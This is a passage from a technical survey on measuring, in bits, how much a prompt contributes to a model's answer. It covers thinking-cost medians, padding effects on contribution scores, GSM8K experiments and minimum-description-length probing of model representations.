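| 1,008 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1,024 | 10 bits | 11 bits |

The best of these cuts comes after 496 tokens. Those tokens save 7 bits of code length and add 5 bits for time, so they are worth keeping. The last 512 double the time without making the answer any more likely.

The total varies between sampled lines of thought, so the evaluator samples many and takes the median. The prompt value, in bits, is the median without the prompt minus the median with it. A prompt can therefore increase this value by making the answer more likely, reducing the thinking needed, or both.

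For example, suppose the typical line of thought gives the answer a probability of 1/2 after 1,000 thinking tokens without the prompt and after 125 with it. If only thinking tokens cost anything, the totals are 1 + log₂ 1,000 and 1 + log₂ 125, and the prompt value is

log₂ (1,000/125) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The same answer now takes an eighth as much thinking time. If the prompt also raised the probability from 1/2 to 1, it would be worth 4 bits. If every attempt used another 200 units to read the question and write the answer, the totals would be 1,200 and 325, and the prompt's value would fall from 3 bits to 1.9. Pass's cost functions count this extra time and the time spent reading the prompt, so a very long hint has to save more time than it takes to read.

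### Bits as a ratio of costs

Pass proves that a prompt value of b bits means that a typical reproduction of the answer costs 2ᵇ times as much without the prompt. The proof imagines an experiment. Someone keeps a line of thought fixed, cut at its best point, and has the model write a final answer after it again and again until the target appears. If each attempt succeeds with probability g, it takes 1/g attempts on average. Each costs κ, so the expected total is κ/g. Its logarithm is

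log₂ (κ/g) = −log₂ g + log₂ κ,

which is the total in the last column of the table above. A line of thought with a total of 10 bits therefore has an expected reproduction cost of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 units. This agrees with the row for 496 tokens, where an attempt costs 512 units and succeeds half the time.

The median matters in this proof because raising 2 to the power of each total in bits preserves the median but not the average. If three lines of thought have totals of 2, 4 and 9 bits, the resulting values are 4, 16 and 512. The median total is 4 bits, and the median value is 2⁴, or 16. The average total is 5 bits, but the average value is about 177, far more than 2⁵, or 32.

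The experiment is about reproducing a known answer, z. To find the best place to cut off the model's thinking, the evaluator has to compute the probability of z after every thinking token. A user who is still looking for the answer can't do this and will often let the model think too long or stop it too early. The user may therefore need more compute than calculated. The ratio between the compute needed with and without the prompt may also differ from 2ᵇ, for example if the prompt makes it easier to tell when the model has thought enough.

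### Typical runs and rare successes

Using the median can give a very different result from using the amount of search required. Suppose that without a hint, 1% of the lines of thought find the key idea and each total 10 bits, while the other 99% miss it and each total 50 bits. With the hint, every line of thought totals 10 bits. The median falls from 50 bits to 10, so the prompt value is 40 bits, which corresponds to a trillionfold reduction in search.

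The hint is much less useful to someone who has a checker and can run many attempts. Without the hint, they could run about 100 attempts at roughly 1,000 tokens each and expect one to succeed, so the hint reduces the tokens they need by a factor of about 100, or 6.6 bits. In this example, the median greatly overstates how much the hint helps them.

The median can also change abruptly when the model barely changes. If the share of lucky lines of thought rises from 49% to 51%, the median without the hint drops from 50 bits to 10, and the hint's value drops from 40 bits to zero, even though the hint would still roughly double the share of attempts that succeed.

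Pass prefers the median because a model may have a one-in-a-billion chance of stumbling on the decisive idea, which tells us little about what it normally does. Such events are also hard to measure, since an evaluator would need about a billion samples to see one. The definition also allows an evaluator to replace the median with the total that the best 20% or the best 80% of the lines of thought achieve, or to report the prompt value for a range of such percentages.

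The count can also include a penalty for luck. If a fraction δ of the lines of thought achieve some total, one adds log₂(1/δ) bits to that total and chooses the δ with the lowest sum. In the example, relying on the lucky 1% gives 10 + 6.6 bits, so the hint is worth 6.6 bits, the same as for the person with a checker. Pass shows that for checkable answers this rule gives exactly the logarithm of Achille and Soatto's search cost, and credits Achille with pointing out the connection. But the best δ may be tiny, which again requires enormous samples.

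With the median fixed in advance, the number of samples needed is moderate. Pass's bound implies that with 64 lines of thought per condition, there is at least a 97% chance that both estimated medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles. Narrowing that range to the 45th and 55th percentiles with 95% confidence would take about 880 lines per condition. In the example above, though, even a narrow range of percentiles could contain the jump from 10 to 50 bits.

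### What a thinking token costs

The value of a prompt also depends on the cost function κ, which the evaluator has to choose. A model can read many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one at a time, so generating is slower. Pass counts each token read as 1 and each token generated as 32, and considers two ways to count thinking. In the first, every attempt generates its thinking from scratch, at 32 per token. In the second, the thinking already exists and the model only rereads it, at 1 per token.

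Suppose the context has 150 tokens and the answer, with its end marker, has 6. A hint cuts the thinking needed from 400 tokens to 50 and changes nothing else. One more token marks the end of the thinking. The costs are:

| How thinking is charged | 400 tokens | 50 tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated each time | 13,174 | 1,974 | 2.7 bits |
| Reread each time | 743 | 393 | 0.9 bits |

The hint has the same effect on the model in both rows, but its value differs by a factor of three. Someone who tries repeatedly from the same line of thought would usually generate the thinking once and reread it afterward, which neither rule matches. If an attempt after 400 tokens succeeds a quarter of the time, this takes 13,174 + 3 × 743 = 15,403 units on average. Generating the thinking every time would take 52,696, and only rereading it would take 2,972. Pass says that the logarithm of such a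 mixed total can replace the standard sum.

Tool calls need to be counted as well. If the model can search the web while it thinks, a single query may return the whole proof, and a measure that counts only tokens would add almost nothing for obtaining it. Pass's framework allows for tool calls but leaves the evaluator to decide how much each one counts.

Using a logarithm also treats a thousandfold increase in thinking as equivalent to a thousandfold drop in the chance of success, because both multiply the expected number of tokens by a thousand. But a company can run a thousand attempts in parallel and have an answer in the time of one, while a single line of thought with a thousand times as many tokens takes a thousand times as long. The longer line of thought may be much worse for someone with a deadline.

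### Twelve word problems

Pass tried the measure on GSM8K. From a random sample of 100 problems, he kept the first twelve whose reference solutions had at least three steps, including the one about the birds at the lake. For each problem, the prompt was the first step of the reference solution.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 64 lines of thought per problem with the prompt and 64 without, or 1,536 in total. None reached the 1,800-token limit. At every possible stopping point, the evaluation ended the thinking, supplied the word "ANSWER:" and computed the probability of the correct number. Pass then calculated the prompt value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distribution.

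With thinking counted at the generating rate, the prompt value was positive at all three percentiles for six of the twelve problems, the same six mentioned earlier. When the model had to answer immediately, the step made the correct number less likely on five of these problems and only slightly more likely on the sixth. The log-ratio for an immediate answer would therefore have classed five useful hints as harmful. When the model could continue from the step, the correct number became likely after fewer thinking tokens than without it.

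Pass reported the probabilities for immediate answers only for these six problems, which it selected because the prompt value was positive with thinking. The five-in-six figure is therefore not an estimate of how often such reversals happen. The result does show that the two measures can disagree in sign, as they did on at least five of the twelve problems.

On the other six problems, the effect of the correct first step was harmful, negligible or mixed. Pass suggests that a step from a human solution may be redundant for this model or may lead it to continue badly. In several cases the step helped at some percentiles and hurt at others, so the median alone would have hidden part of its effect.

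Counting thinking at the reading rate brought several positive values close to zero. In those cases the hint seems mainly to have saved time, because the unaided model could reach a similar probability by thinking longer. In other cases a substantial advantage remained, which suggests that the hint also steered the model toward the right answer. Pass repeated the calculation with generating weighted between 8 and 256 times as heavily as reading, to show how much the values depend on the choice of 32.

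Pass put the step at the start of the model's own thinking, where it had more effect than in the user's message. This placement fits the aim of valuing a piece of finished work that the model can build on. But a user who types a hint into a chat window usually can't put it there, so the values may be too high for ordinary hints.

A supplied step counts as context, at 1 unit per token, whereas the model's own thinking counts as 32 units per token. If the model would have written the same 40-token step itself, supplying it reduces the count for that step from 1,280 units to 40. A hint can therefore have a positive value even if the model would have written the same thing without it. That value is a reasonable measure of computing saved, but it is not evidence that the model lacked the idea.

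Pass presents the experiment as an illustration. It covers only twelve easy problems and one small model, and the problems come from GSM8K's training set, so the model may have seen some of them before. The target was always a short number. A proof of several hundred tokens would be a harder test, because its code length would also include the choice of wording, which the thinking might leave open even after working out the mathematics.

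The measure is difficult to apply to larger commercial models because the evaluator needs the probability of every token in the target answer after every possible cut, and has to be able to stop the model's thinking at any point and make it answer. Companies often don't release these probabilities, and many also hide the thinking. With access to the weights, the calculation is manageable. A 6-token answer with 64 lines of thought of 1,800 tokens each takes roughly 800,000 token evaluations per condition, and a 300-token proof takes about 35 million. If a checker's verdict replaces the exact text, the evaluator no longer needs the probabilities and only has to record how much thinking each attempt takes before the checker accepts it.

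## What counts as the answer

In the GSM8K experiment, Pass scored only the final number, so the wording of the solution didn't matter. For a proof or an essay, someone has to decide whether the target answer is the exact text, any text that a checker accepts, or something in between. This choice can affect a prompt's measured contribution more than the prompt's content does.

### A proof with a random string attached

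Pass imagines a model that proves a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős without help. Someone then inserts a random string into the text, leaving the proof valid, and declares the whole text the target answer. The prompt contains only the string, in a form that the model copies reliably.

Suppose the proof takes 120 bits and the string has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. At 16.6 bits per token, the string takes 332 bits, so the whole text takes 452. If copying the string takes 2 bits, the text takes 122 bits with the prompt, and the prompt is worth 330 bits. A hint that gave the key idea and cut the proof from 120 bits to 20 would be worth 100 bits. The string is worth more than three times as much, although it adds nothing to the mathematics.

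Pass doesn't regard this as a fault in the formula, which correctly measures how hard the declared text is to produce. A random string, for example, is very hard to produce but has no value. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that neither Shannon's nor Kolmogorov's measure singles out useful information.

Padding has the opposite effect on the adversarial compression ratio. If a 6-token prompt produces a memorized quotation of 24 tokens, the ratio is 4. If 20 random tokens are added to the quotation, the prompt has to supply those too, so it would need about 26 tokens for a text of 44. The ratio would fall to 1.7, even though the model remembers the quotation just as well.

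### Eight copied codes

The human contribution score of Xie and colleagues divides the bits a prompt saves by the bits the text takes without the prompt. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested how padding the prompt affects this score. They asked seven models to write news articles from titles and to include eight invented details, such as the code "PX-7A9-A11" and the measurement "244.6 ms". The details raised the average score by 13 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the model. In a comparison on 30 articles, adding the details to a title-only request raised the score by 20 points, while adding a summary of the article instead raised it by 17.

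The request for codes also changed the articles, so Amin and colleagues ran a second test with the text held fixed. They added a line with eight codes to each finished article and scored the result twice, with and without the codes in the recorded prompt. Including the codes in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points, and every article's score rose under every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 17 to 68. A prompt with different codes of the same form produced part of the gain, but the exact codes added another 16 to 29 points.

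The reason is that the score of a text is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, where each part's weight is its share of the total code length. In an example from Amin and colleagues, the body of an article has a code length of 400 units and a score of 0.40. The codes add 100 units and have a score of 0.95, because the prompt makes them almost certain. The score of the whole text is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

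Padding therefore pulls the score toward the padding's own score. When a person supplied a full draft and the model only polished it, the score was already about 0.85, and the codes didn't raise it. Pass's measure has no such ceiling, because it adds up bits without dividing by the total.

An evaluator could ignore codes and numbers, but this would also remove real measurements. Names, quotations and technical terms can earn credit in the same way. An identifier that is irrelevant to a news story may be essential in a laboratory protocol. Deciding what is padding requires knowing what the text is for, which its probabilities don't show.

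### Scoring the object instead of the text

As one remedy, Pass suggests scoring a canonical form, a standard way of writing the object that leaves no room for additions. For a word problem, "1,300 birds" and "thirteen hundred" would both become 1300. This works well for numbers, but proofs in ordinary prose have no agreed standard form. Any chosen form will also discard some differences between proofs. If it keeps only the logical steps, a hint that made the explanation clearer gets no credit.

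A looser version adds up the probabilities of all texts with the same meaning. If a model always writes a correct proof, in one of a million equally likely wordings, specifying a particular wording takes about 20 bits, but getting a correct proof takes none. If the model writes a correct proof only once in a million attempts, getting one takes about 20 bits even when all wordings are counted.

Nobody can list every wording, so one has to sample texts and group them. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this to measure how varied a model's responses are. It averages the log-probability over the tokens instead of summing it, so that long responses don't seem less likely just for being long. This makes sense for measuring variety, but the results are no longer code lengths.

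If a program can check the answer, the target can be the program's verdict. In Pass's version, the proof has to appear in the model's thinking, and the only output is "accept" or "reject". The outcome is certain at every point where the evaluator might cut the thinking short. "Accept" therefore has a code length of zero if the thinking so far contains a valid proof, and an infinite code length if it doesn't. Only the cost of thinking remains. Let τ be the median cost of reaching the first accepted proof. The prompt value is then

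log₂ (τ without the prompt / τ with the prompt).

If the median falls from 64,000 units to 4,000, the prompt supplies log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A prompt that contains only a random string supplies zero bits or a slightly negative number, because the model has to read the string and it doesn't help with the proof.

The formula requires both medians to be finite. Suppose the model finds a proof in 40% of its runs without a hint and in 90% with one. More than half of the unaided runs never succeed, so their median is infinite and the formula can't assign a value to a hint that clearly helps. The 20th percentile would be finite in both cases. A verdict also treats all accepted answers alike. A hint that leads to a more illuminating proof scores no higher, and a program that passes its tests by storing the expected outputs counts as a solution.

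For texts that no program can check, Pass proposes having another model, which doesn't see the prompt, reword the answer before it is scored, without changing its meaning. This should remove a random string hidden in the choice of synonyms, whereas a real idea should help the model produce any version of the proof. Pass leaves testing this proposal to future work.

The rewriting model would have to recognize padding, which might be hard with the invented codes from the news articles. A careful editor would keep "244.6 ms" because it looks like a result. Someone also has to check that the rewritten text still means the same, and language models are unreliable at this. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models' average ratings of the similarity between a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 to 52. The models were more lenient on average when unrelated text surrounded the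 altered sentence, so a reversed step might be more likely to go unnoticed in a long, padded proof.

Some evidence suggests that a measure based on meaning can resist padding. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) scores responses with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Irrelevant or repeated material barely changed the scores, while new and relevant material raised them considerably. But the irrelevant material was chosen for its low embedding similarity to the question, so an embedding-based score was likely to ignore it. Such a score also doesn't measure how much more probable a prompt made an answer.

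### Approximate answers and specifications

The length of the shortest prompt also depends on how exactly the output has to match. Cosma defines soft prompting complexity as the length of the shortest plausible prompt whose output lies within a distance ε of the target text. "Soft" refers to this tolerance, not to soft prompts. When Alice has a model expand her notes into an email, she may need 30 tokens of notes to get one exact email, but 20 might be enough if a few words can differ. Raising ε never makes the shortest prompt longer, and with a large enough ε an empty prompt will do.

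The result depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the number of changed words, adding "not" to one step of a 300-word proof creates a distance of only one, although it probably ruins the proof. By the same measure, a French translation is very far from the original, even though it may leave the mathematics intact.

*Prompt Minimization* (2026) tries something similar in practice, searching for shorter versions of long instructions and using an automatic score to check that the outputs stay close in meaning. The searches reliably found much shorter prompts. Since the target is whatever the original prompt produced, these results show how much of an instruction is redundant, but not how short a prompt for an independently chosen answer could be.

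Cosma also defines behavioral prompting complexity, the length of the shortest plausible prompt that leads to any output meeting a specification. For a theorem, the specification might be "a valid proof of this statement". If the model can prove the theorem, the statement and a request for a proof are enough. If it can't, the prompt may have to contain the key step or even the whole proof. This is closer to a test of ability than asking for one exact text. It also makes padding the proof with a random string pointless, because the proof meets the specification without it. But the result depends on the specification, and a loose one allows the same shortcuts as a weak checker. Cosma presents these definitions as the basis of a research agenda.

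### When the answer is only two bits

Short answers cause the opposite difficulty, because they contain too few bits to measure. If four options are equally likely, the right one takes 2 bits, so no prompt can save more than 2 bits on it. A prompt also can't be much shorter than an answer this short. A hint that explains the relevant chemistry may take hundreds of bits, while the letter "B" takes about two. A comparison of lengths would favor the letter, even though it teaches the model nothing.

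The remedy is to use one prompt for many questions. Suppose a prompt takes 300 bits and lowers the average cost of an answer from 2 bits to 0.5. For N questions, the total cost is 2N bits without the prompt and 300 + 0.5N with it. These are equal when

N = 300 / (2 − 0.5) = 200.

With more than 200 questions, the prompt saves more bits than are needed to encode it. This comparison uses a two-part code from minimum description length, with the prompt as the model and the answers as the data. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) applies a similar criterion to other kinds of help, counting a capability as helpful when it shortens the description of all the labels in a dataset.

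The prompt could also simply list the answers. A list needs at least 2 bits per question, so it grows as fast as the answers do:

| Questions | No prompt | 300-bit method | List of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 bits | 325 bits | at least 100 bits |
| 200 | 400 bits | 400 bits | at least 400 bits |
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 800 bits | at least 2,000 bits |

Listing the answers in the prompt never saves any bits, however many questions there are. A prompt that states a method is the same length for 1,000 questions as for 50, and it also helps with questions its author has never seen.

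Subtracting the prompt's length in bits from what it saves also limits how much a search can gain by luck. If the correct options were chosen at random, the chance that even one possible prompt would save b bits overall is at most 2⁻ᵇ, for the same reason that few random strings have short programs. A saving of 1,200 bits on 1,000 questions is therefore not luck, even if someone searched every possible prompt. But a saving that isn't luck doesn't have to come from knowledge of the subject. If B is correct 40% of the time and each of the other three options 20%, a prompt that mentions this saves about 0.08 bits per question. Over 1,000 questions that is 78 bits, which could easily be more than the length of a short sentence stating the pattern.

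The same accounting applies to soft prompts. *Soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* uses optimized soft prompts to measure how far a model is from a target behavior, with demonstrations in language, chess and pathfinding. But Kuratov and colleagues stored about 2,120 bits in a single vector, enough to hold the answers to about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Success on fewer questions might therefore mean only that the vector contains a list of the answers.

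### Prompts tested on many questions

Madras, Safyan and Zhang provide data for such a calculation in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). They searched for prompts that would help Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether online comments were hate speech. They gave each prompt a penalty based on its log-probability under a language model, as *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) had done. One search that included this penalty produced "Is this hate speech?" Another aimed only at accuracy and produced a much longer question that mentioned race, religion and intent to cause harm.

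If their logarithms are natural, the short question takes about 25 bits and the long one about 120. The error rates during the search were 13.1% and 8.7%. At these rates, correcting the model's mistakes would take about 0.56 and 0.43 bits per comment. For 160 comments, the largest number used to test any of the prompts, the totals are:

| Prompt | Bits for the prompt | Bits for the answers | Total |
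|---|---|---|---|
| None (yes and no equally likely) | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Short question | 25 | 90 | 115 |
| Long question | 120 | 68 | 188 |

By this count, the short question saves more bits than it takes to write down and the long one doesn't, although the long one led to fewer errors during the search. On new comments, the short question had the lower error rate, 11.2% compared with 14.1%. This is consistent with the extra words partly fitting the particular comments in the search, but two prompts are too few to establish it.

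The number of bits in a prompt also depends on its context. These figures are for prompts that follow an introduction mentioning hate speech. That introduction reduced a handwritten question, "Does this input contain hate speech?", from about 57 bits to 39.

Yu and colleagues proved that, ignoring some smaller terms, a prompt's performance on a sample of questions reliably predicts its performance on new ones only if the sample has more questions than the prompt has tokens. With fewer questions, the prompt may have room to fit each one separately.

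Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a whole task in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given average score when it has access to a model. They count the bits of the program's code and of any compressed prompt it contains. This extends a branch of Kolmogorov's theory that allows approximate outputs. That branch measures closeness to one text, whereas they use the average score over all the questions.

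On GSM8K, three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. At 10 bits per answer, a list of answers of the same length would cover about 436 problems and would not help with any others.

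## Probing by minimum description length

Research on the internal workings of language models has its own version of the credit problem. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's internal states, and researchers usually use probing to find out what they contain. They leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from the states. For example, a probe might predict whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, researchers take this as evidence that the states contain the property.

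But a probe can succeed without much help from the model, just as a prompt can succeed by containing the answer. The model's state for a word nearly always identifies the word, so a probe with enough capacity can learn that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is usually a noun. Its accuracy would then come mostly from its own training labels.

### Tags that the model can't know

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task. To find out how much a probe learns by itself, they also train it on a control task. Each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. The model can't have learned these tags, because they were made up after the model was trained, so the probe has to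 memorize them word by word.

They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. These are some of their results for tagging parts of speech, with states from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

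The three probes perform about equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 neurons does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The control task serves the same purpose here as a matched comparison does for memorized text.

Selectivity also has problems. It depends heavily on the size of the probe, and Hewitt and Liang chose some of their settings by hand to make selectivity large. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the random tags may make the control task rather trivial and unlike natural language. The probe only has to look up the random tag for each word, whereas a real tag often depends on the rest of the sentence.

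### Paying for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. They imagine a sender who has the states x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a receiver who has only the states. The question is how many bits it takes to send the labels. If there are K possible labels and nobody uses a probe, it takes n log₂ K bits. For their 950,028 training words and 45 tags, that is about five million bits. If both sides already had a trained probe, it would take only

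−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits,

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

However, the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, because the sender trained it on labels the receiver hasn't seen yet. The sender therefore has to convey the probe as well, and those bits count toward the total. A probe that relies on a simple pattern in the states takes far fewer bits to convey than one that has memorized thousands of separate words.

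Mutual information alone would not show this difference. Processing a sentence can't add information about its tags, so by that measure a model's representations could never improve on the raw text. Code length can fall from one layer to the next because it also depends on how hard the tags are to extract.

One way to convey the probe is to send its weights. The largest probe in these experiments has about two million, and at 16 bits each they would take 33 million bits, more than six times what the labels take without any probe. The variational code avoids most of this by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and the sender picks a narrower distribution β that still predicts the labels well. The code length is

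L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where θ stands for the weights and E_β for the average over weights drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the cost of the probe in bits. If α allows a weight anywhere between −1 and 1, and the probe works as long as the weight lies within some range of width 1/2, that weight costs log₂(2/0.5) = 2 bits. A weight that can take any value costs nothing.

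The other way is the online code, in which nobody sends any weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. If the blocks end after t₁, t₂, …, t_S labels, with t_S = n, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the code length is

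L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their states),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. The receiver can rebuild every version of the probe from labels that have already arrived, which is why, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, the code conveys the probe implicitly.

### The online code with numbers

Suppose 80 words each have one of four tags, so sending the tags without a probe takes 160 bits. The sender divides the tags into blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The table compares two invented models. The tags are easy to read from model A's states but hard to read from model B's.

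| Labels in block | Labels the probe has seen | Bits per label, A | Bits for block, A | Bits per label, B | Bits for block, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Total: 80 | | | 50 | | 110 |

Suppose that after training on all 80 labels, both probes need only 0.1 bits per label. An evaluator who tested only the finished probes would see no difference between the models, but the online code is longer for model B because its probe needed many more examples to reach that level.

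Sending the labels with the finished probe would take 8 bits for either model. Voita and Titov treat the rest, 42 bits for A and 102 for B, as the description length of the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this length as the area between the learning curve and its final level on a plot of bits per label against the number of labels seen. The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues is similar, but it subtracts the bits needed to send new labels instead.

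The 42 bits are not the length of the shortest description of the probe. Finzi and colleagues found that online estimates like this one were typically several times larger than estimates from a more elaborate code. Comparing two online code lengths from the same training procedure is safer than interpreting either one alone.

### Real and random tags in bits

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Each cell gives the figure for real tags and then the one for random tags, with code lengths in thousands of bits:

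| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 gives a word the same state in every sentence. The probe is therefore more accurate on random tags, which are fixed for each word, than on real tags, which can change with the sentence ("run" can be a noun or a verb). However, the random tags take 75% more bits than the real ones under the online code. In layer 1, where the states reflect the rest of the sentence, they take more than five times as many.

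The random tags take so many bits because no pattern connects one word's tag to another's. If a text has 40,000 distinct words and each random tag takes about 4 bits, no code can send the tags in fewer than about 160,000 bits on average. But once the probe has learned a word's tag, later occurrences of the word take almost no bits. So a probe trained on nearly a million labels can be very accurate on tags that have no pattern.

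Voita and Titov say that for layer 0, code length is correct and accuracy is not. That seems a little strong, since the random tags are easier to recover from layer 0 once the probe has enough training. Accuracy measures how well the trained probe performs, while code length also counts the effort needed to reach that performance. Code length is the better measure of what the model contributed.

The variational code also produces a smaller probe for real tags than for random ones, because its training removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save. For layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 33 and 49 with real tags, and to 214 and 137 with random ones.

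Voita and Titov then varied the size of the probe, using one or two hidden layers with between 50 and 1,000 neurons each. In eight of the ten settings, the probe on layer 0 was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags had the shorter online code in all ten. The code for real tags stayed between 163,000 and 173,000 bits, while the code for random tags varied much more with probe size, from 275,000 to 438,000 bits.

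Code length was also steadier than accuracy when only the random seed changed. On real tags, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). Ranking the layers by code length gave the same order with all five seeds, and the differences between layers were large.

In a further test, they kept ELMo's layer 0 but replaced all the weights above it with random ones. Probes still tagged parts of speech from layer 1 with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The gap in online code length was larger, with 294,000 bits for the random weights and 192,000 for the trained model. The results were mixed for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter with random weights (54,300 bits against 56,800), but the online code was shorter with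 the trained model (55,000 against 65,000), so the choice of code can decide the result when the difference is this small.

### What researchers probe for now

Both methods are still in use, although ELMo is out of date. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy, and researchers have adapted them to reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by learning each state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by about 0.28 on average with a Llama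 model and about 0.26 with a Qwen model.

Researchers have also applied code length to other properties and other kinds of model. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to look for features of speech sounds in models of word forms. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measures how easily a probe can tell a person's gender from a model's states for a short biography. Some techniques for reducing gender bias made the model's output less biased but made gender easier to read from its states.

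One recent use comes close to measuring how much the prompt supplied. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a model might have learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, while the passage places the headquarters in Ankara. The answer then shows whether the model relied on the passage or on its training.

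Sun and colleagues tested whether popular explanation methods, which score each word of the prompt by its importance, also reveal this. They trained a probe to predict whether the answer came from the prompt or from memory, using the five highest scores in the passage, and measured the length of the online code in bits per answer. They also computed mutual information, which tends to overfit because it has no penalty for complexity. The two measures showed similar trends. With contradictory passages, the best method typically removed only about 20% of the uncertainty about the source, as measured by mutual information. Two widely used methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention, removed only about 9%.

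### Help that shortens the labels

The online code can also measure the value of help that a learner gets with every question. *Rissanen Data Analysis*, by Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho, defines a capability as a function f that adds something to each input, such as the answer to a simpler subquestion. The capability is helpful if

L(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N, f) < L(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N).

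Here the x's are the questions themselves, and L is ideally the length of the shortest program that produces the labels. That length can't be computed, so Perez and colleagues use the online code, with a language model as the learner instead of a small probe. The saving corresponds to Kolmogorov's K(z) − K(z|p), with f in place of the prompt and a set of labels in place of one text.

One experiment tested the capability of knowing the word order on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The baseline was the number of bits the labels would take if the learner knew only how common each label was. The labels took about 75% of that number when the words were shuffled and about 50% when they were in order. For 10,000 questions and three equally common labels, the baseline would be about 15,850 bits, so word order would save roughly 4,000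 bits, or 0.4 bits per question. Earlier studies had concluded that models ignore word order on such tasks, but they had shuffled the text only after training.

These figures depend on the learner. To reduce this dependence, Perez and colleagues trained ten models at each stage and encoded the next block with whichever gave the shortest code. Identifying the chosen model takes 3.3 bits per block, which adds only about 27 bits over eight blocks. They still interpret a code length only by comparing it with others from the same learning procedure.

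Adding up the code length over the whole learning curve can reveal help that a final score does not show. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, one model gained most from answers to subquestions when it had a moderate amount of training data. With more data, it did increasingly well without them. Perez and colleagues suggest that this is partly why some earlier studies, which looked only at final performance, found little benefit.

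The method doesn't distinguish text that helps the learner reason from text that gives away the answer. For another task like MNLI, people who knew the correct labels wrote explanations for them. In one example, the first sentence described a man and woman dancing in a crowd, the second claimed they "dance alone", and the explanation was "Being in a crowd means not alone." Adding these explanations greatly shortened the code, even when the learner didn't see the sentences they explained. Some of that saving probably came from wording that gave away the label, as a parrot prompt would.

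### From probe to prompt

A probe is to a model's states roughly what a prompt is to the whole model:

| Probing | Prompting |
|---|---|
| Fixed internal states | Fixed model |
| Probe | Prompt |
| Labels | Target answers |
| Bits to convey the probe | Bits to write down the prompt |
| Bits for the labels, given states and probe | Bits for the answers, given model and prompt |
| Probe learns the task itself | Prompt contains the answer |

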